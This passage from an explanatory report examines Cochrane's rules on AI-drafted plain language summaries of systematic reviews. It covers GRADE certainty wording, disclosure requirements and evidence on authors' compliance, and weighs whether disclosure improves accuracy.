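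One weakness of Cochrane's guidance is that it suggests the wording for very low certainty whenever the best estimate shows a large effect but the confidence interval includes no effect, or a large effect in the opposite direction. Reviewers might have rated the certainty of such a finding as low, for which the standard word is "may". An author who followed the guidance and wrote "it is unclear if" would then understate the rating.

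The other weakness is in a sample text about a solution used in fertility treatment. The first sentence correctly states that the solution "probably increases" live births. The second omits "probably" and states that, from a starting chance of 33%, such solutions "increase the chance of a live birth to between 37% and 44%". The word returns in the third sentence, but a writer who quoted only the figures would present a moderate-certainty finding as high-certainty. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues based their GPT-4o prompt on this guidance, and anyone who does the same should correct the example first.

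### Cochrane's rules on AI

In November 2025, Cochrane and three other organisations that produce or publish evidence syntheses adopted a joint policy on AI. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr et al., 2025) allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the review's rigour or integrity. They remain responsible for the result, and people must oversee the AI's work.

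Authors must declare any AI that "makes or suggests judgements". The policy's examples include GRADE ratings, text that summarises the overall strength of the evidence, and plain language summaries. Authors must therefore report using a model to draft the plain language summary, even if people did everything else. They should name the tool, its version and the date, explain why it was suitable, and describe its limitations and any interest they have in it. Where practical, they should also publish their prompts and the model's output, and describe how they verified it.

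The policy rests on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations by more than 30 researchers from several organisations. The third RAISE paper, on choosing and using tools, sorts uses of AI into five categories, from "acceptable for use" to "not acceptable for use". In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy, explains that no tool based on a language model is yet in the top category. Authors who use one must either check its output or test the tool within their own review. According to the definitions that Cochrane reproduces, checking typically means that a person reads the entire output and corrects it where necessary.

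RAISE also seems to distinguish simplifying a conclusion from reaching one. *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, an interpretation of the guidance by the software company Nested Knowledge, lists plain language summaries of human-produced syntheses among the most suitable uses of AI for generating text. It does not recommend letting a model summarise or interpret results across several studies. This distinction fits the evidence on models' abilities. But Nested Knowledge has no formal connection with RAISE, and its interpretation still places text generation in general in a category where people should extensively refine the output.

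These rules don't specify how accurate a tool must be. Flemyng acknowledges that nobody has agreed what counts as "good enough". For CESAR, a study of AI tools in about 15 Cochrane review updates, the researchers set their own limits. For example, they will stop using a tool if it finds fewer than 80% of the relevant studies, or if more than 3% of the data it extracts contain major errors. The limits cover only screening, data extraction and ease of use, so CESAR will not show how often a tool can change "may" to "will" in summaries before Cochrane should stop using it for them.

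The published evidence does little to help authors justify using a tool. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 studies that tested models on tasks such as screening and data extraction. In 99.8% of the 440 tests, the researchers did not report setting aside the test data before adjusting their prompts. Without that precaution, a prompt can be fitted too closely to the test cases and perform worse on the next review.

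Cochrane's most specific rule about AI and certainty applies to translation. Under its guidance for translators, someone who knows the language and the subject must revise all AI-assisted text and make sure that its terms match GRADE wording. The guidance classes plain language summaries as "high-risk content" because errors could mislead readers. Pitcher and colleagues warn that "probably" has no single equivalent in Chinese and that French has at least three ways to translate "may". The joint policy has no equivalent instruction for summaries that AI drafts in English, although a model can omit a "may" just as easily when it simplifies English text.

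Here is how Cochrane's rules compare with the committee's:

| Question | ICMJE's rules on AI | Cochrane's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Must authors write a plain language summary? | Not covered | Yes |
| May AI draft it? | Yes, if people review and edit the text | Yes, if authors justify the tool and oversee its use |
| Who learns that AI drafted it? | Editors, and readers of the article | Readers of the full review |
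| Must the summary convey certainty? | Not covered | Yes, under the template's guidance |
| Must someone check AI wording against GRADE wording? | Not covered | Explicitly for translations only |

### Disclosure and accuracy

Suppose a summary of the probiotics trials included this passage:

> AI drafted this summary, and the authors reviewed it. Probiotics reduce the number of children who get diarrhoea while taking antibiotics.

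The second sentence would be two levels too certain even if the first were true. An author who used a model without disclosing it, but published "may reduce", would have broken the rules and still given parents an accurate account of the evidence.

Disclosure can still make errors easier to find. An editor who knows that a model wrote the draft can look for the mistakes that models tend to make, such as leaving out qualifiers. If researchers discovered after publication that one version of a model often overstated weak findings, Cochrane could use its records of the tool and version to find the summaries that version had drafted and check them again. Authors might also read a draft more carefully if they have to sign a declaration about it, though none of the studies here tested this.

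The main argument against relying on disclosure is that it shows how a text was written, not whether it is accurate. It could also lead editors to check the wrong summaries. In the Danish trial, the human-written summaries described the limitations of the evidence less well than GPT-4o's did, and an editor who checked only the declared AI drafts would have missed the weaker summaries.

Patients may not see the disclosure either. Cochrane's review template has a section called "Disclosure of AI use", but people often read the plain language summary on its own, and the joint policy does not require a notice in the summary itself.

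Disclosure also depends on honesty, and editors cannot easily detect undisclosed use of a language model. In a study by Ágústsdóttir and colleagues, assessors mistook GPT-4o's summaries for human writing 57% of the time.

Compliance with disclosure rules seems to be poor. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* (Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal, 2026) reports that researchers have detected AI-generated text in nearly 90% of orthopaedic publications, yet very few authors publicly disclose using AI. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers, in which 17% of mid-career researchers admitted using AI to write part of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47% had not done so but would be willing to.

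The orthopaedic figures probably exaggerate how many authors broke a rule, because detection software makes mistakes and many journals do not require authors to declare help with spelling and grammar. Both sets of figures cover research articles in general, so the rate for plain language summaries could be different.

Some authors may not disclose their use of AI because they do not know whether it will count against them. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, argues that journals seldom explain how they treat a declaration, so authors may fear that reviewers will mark down a polished manuscript if they know AI helped with it. Matsubara also finds no clear line between editing, which authors must often declare, and grammar checking, which they need not.

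Flemyng and colleagues generally don't require authors to declare AI that only improves spelling, grammar or structure, but such edits can also change how certain a finding sounds. An author who asks a model to tidy the English of a finished summary might reasonably declare nothing, yet the model could delete "may" to make a sentence more direct. That small edit would change the conclusion more than a complete rewrite that kept the qualifier.

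Journals could do more to enforce their policies. The European Association of Science Editors' *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024) urges them to monitor whether authors follow AI policies and to report regularly on breaches. Better enforcement would produce more declarations, but it alone would not make the summaries more accurate.

A more useful declaration would describe the check as well as the tool, such as "One author compared every finding in this summary with its GRADE rating." Cochrane already asks authors who use AI to report how they verified its output, so it would only have to specify this check. It could also ask authors who write their own summaries to report the same check.
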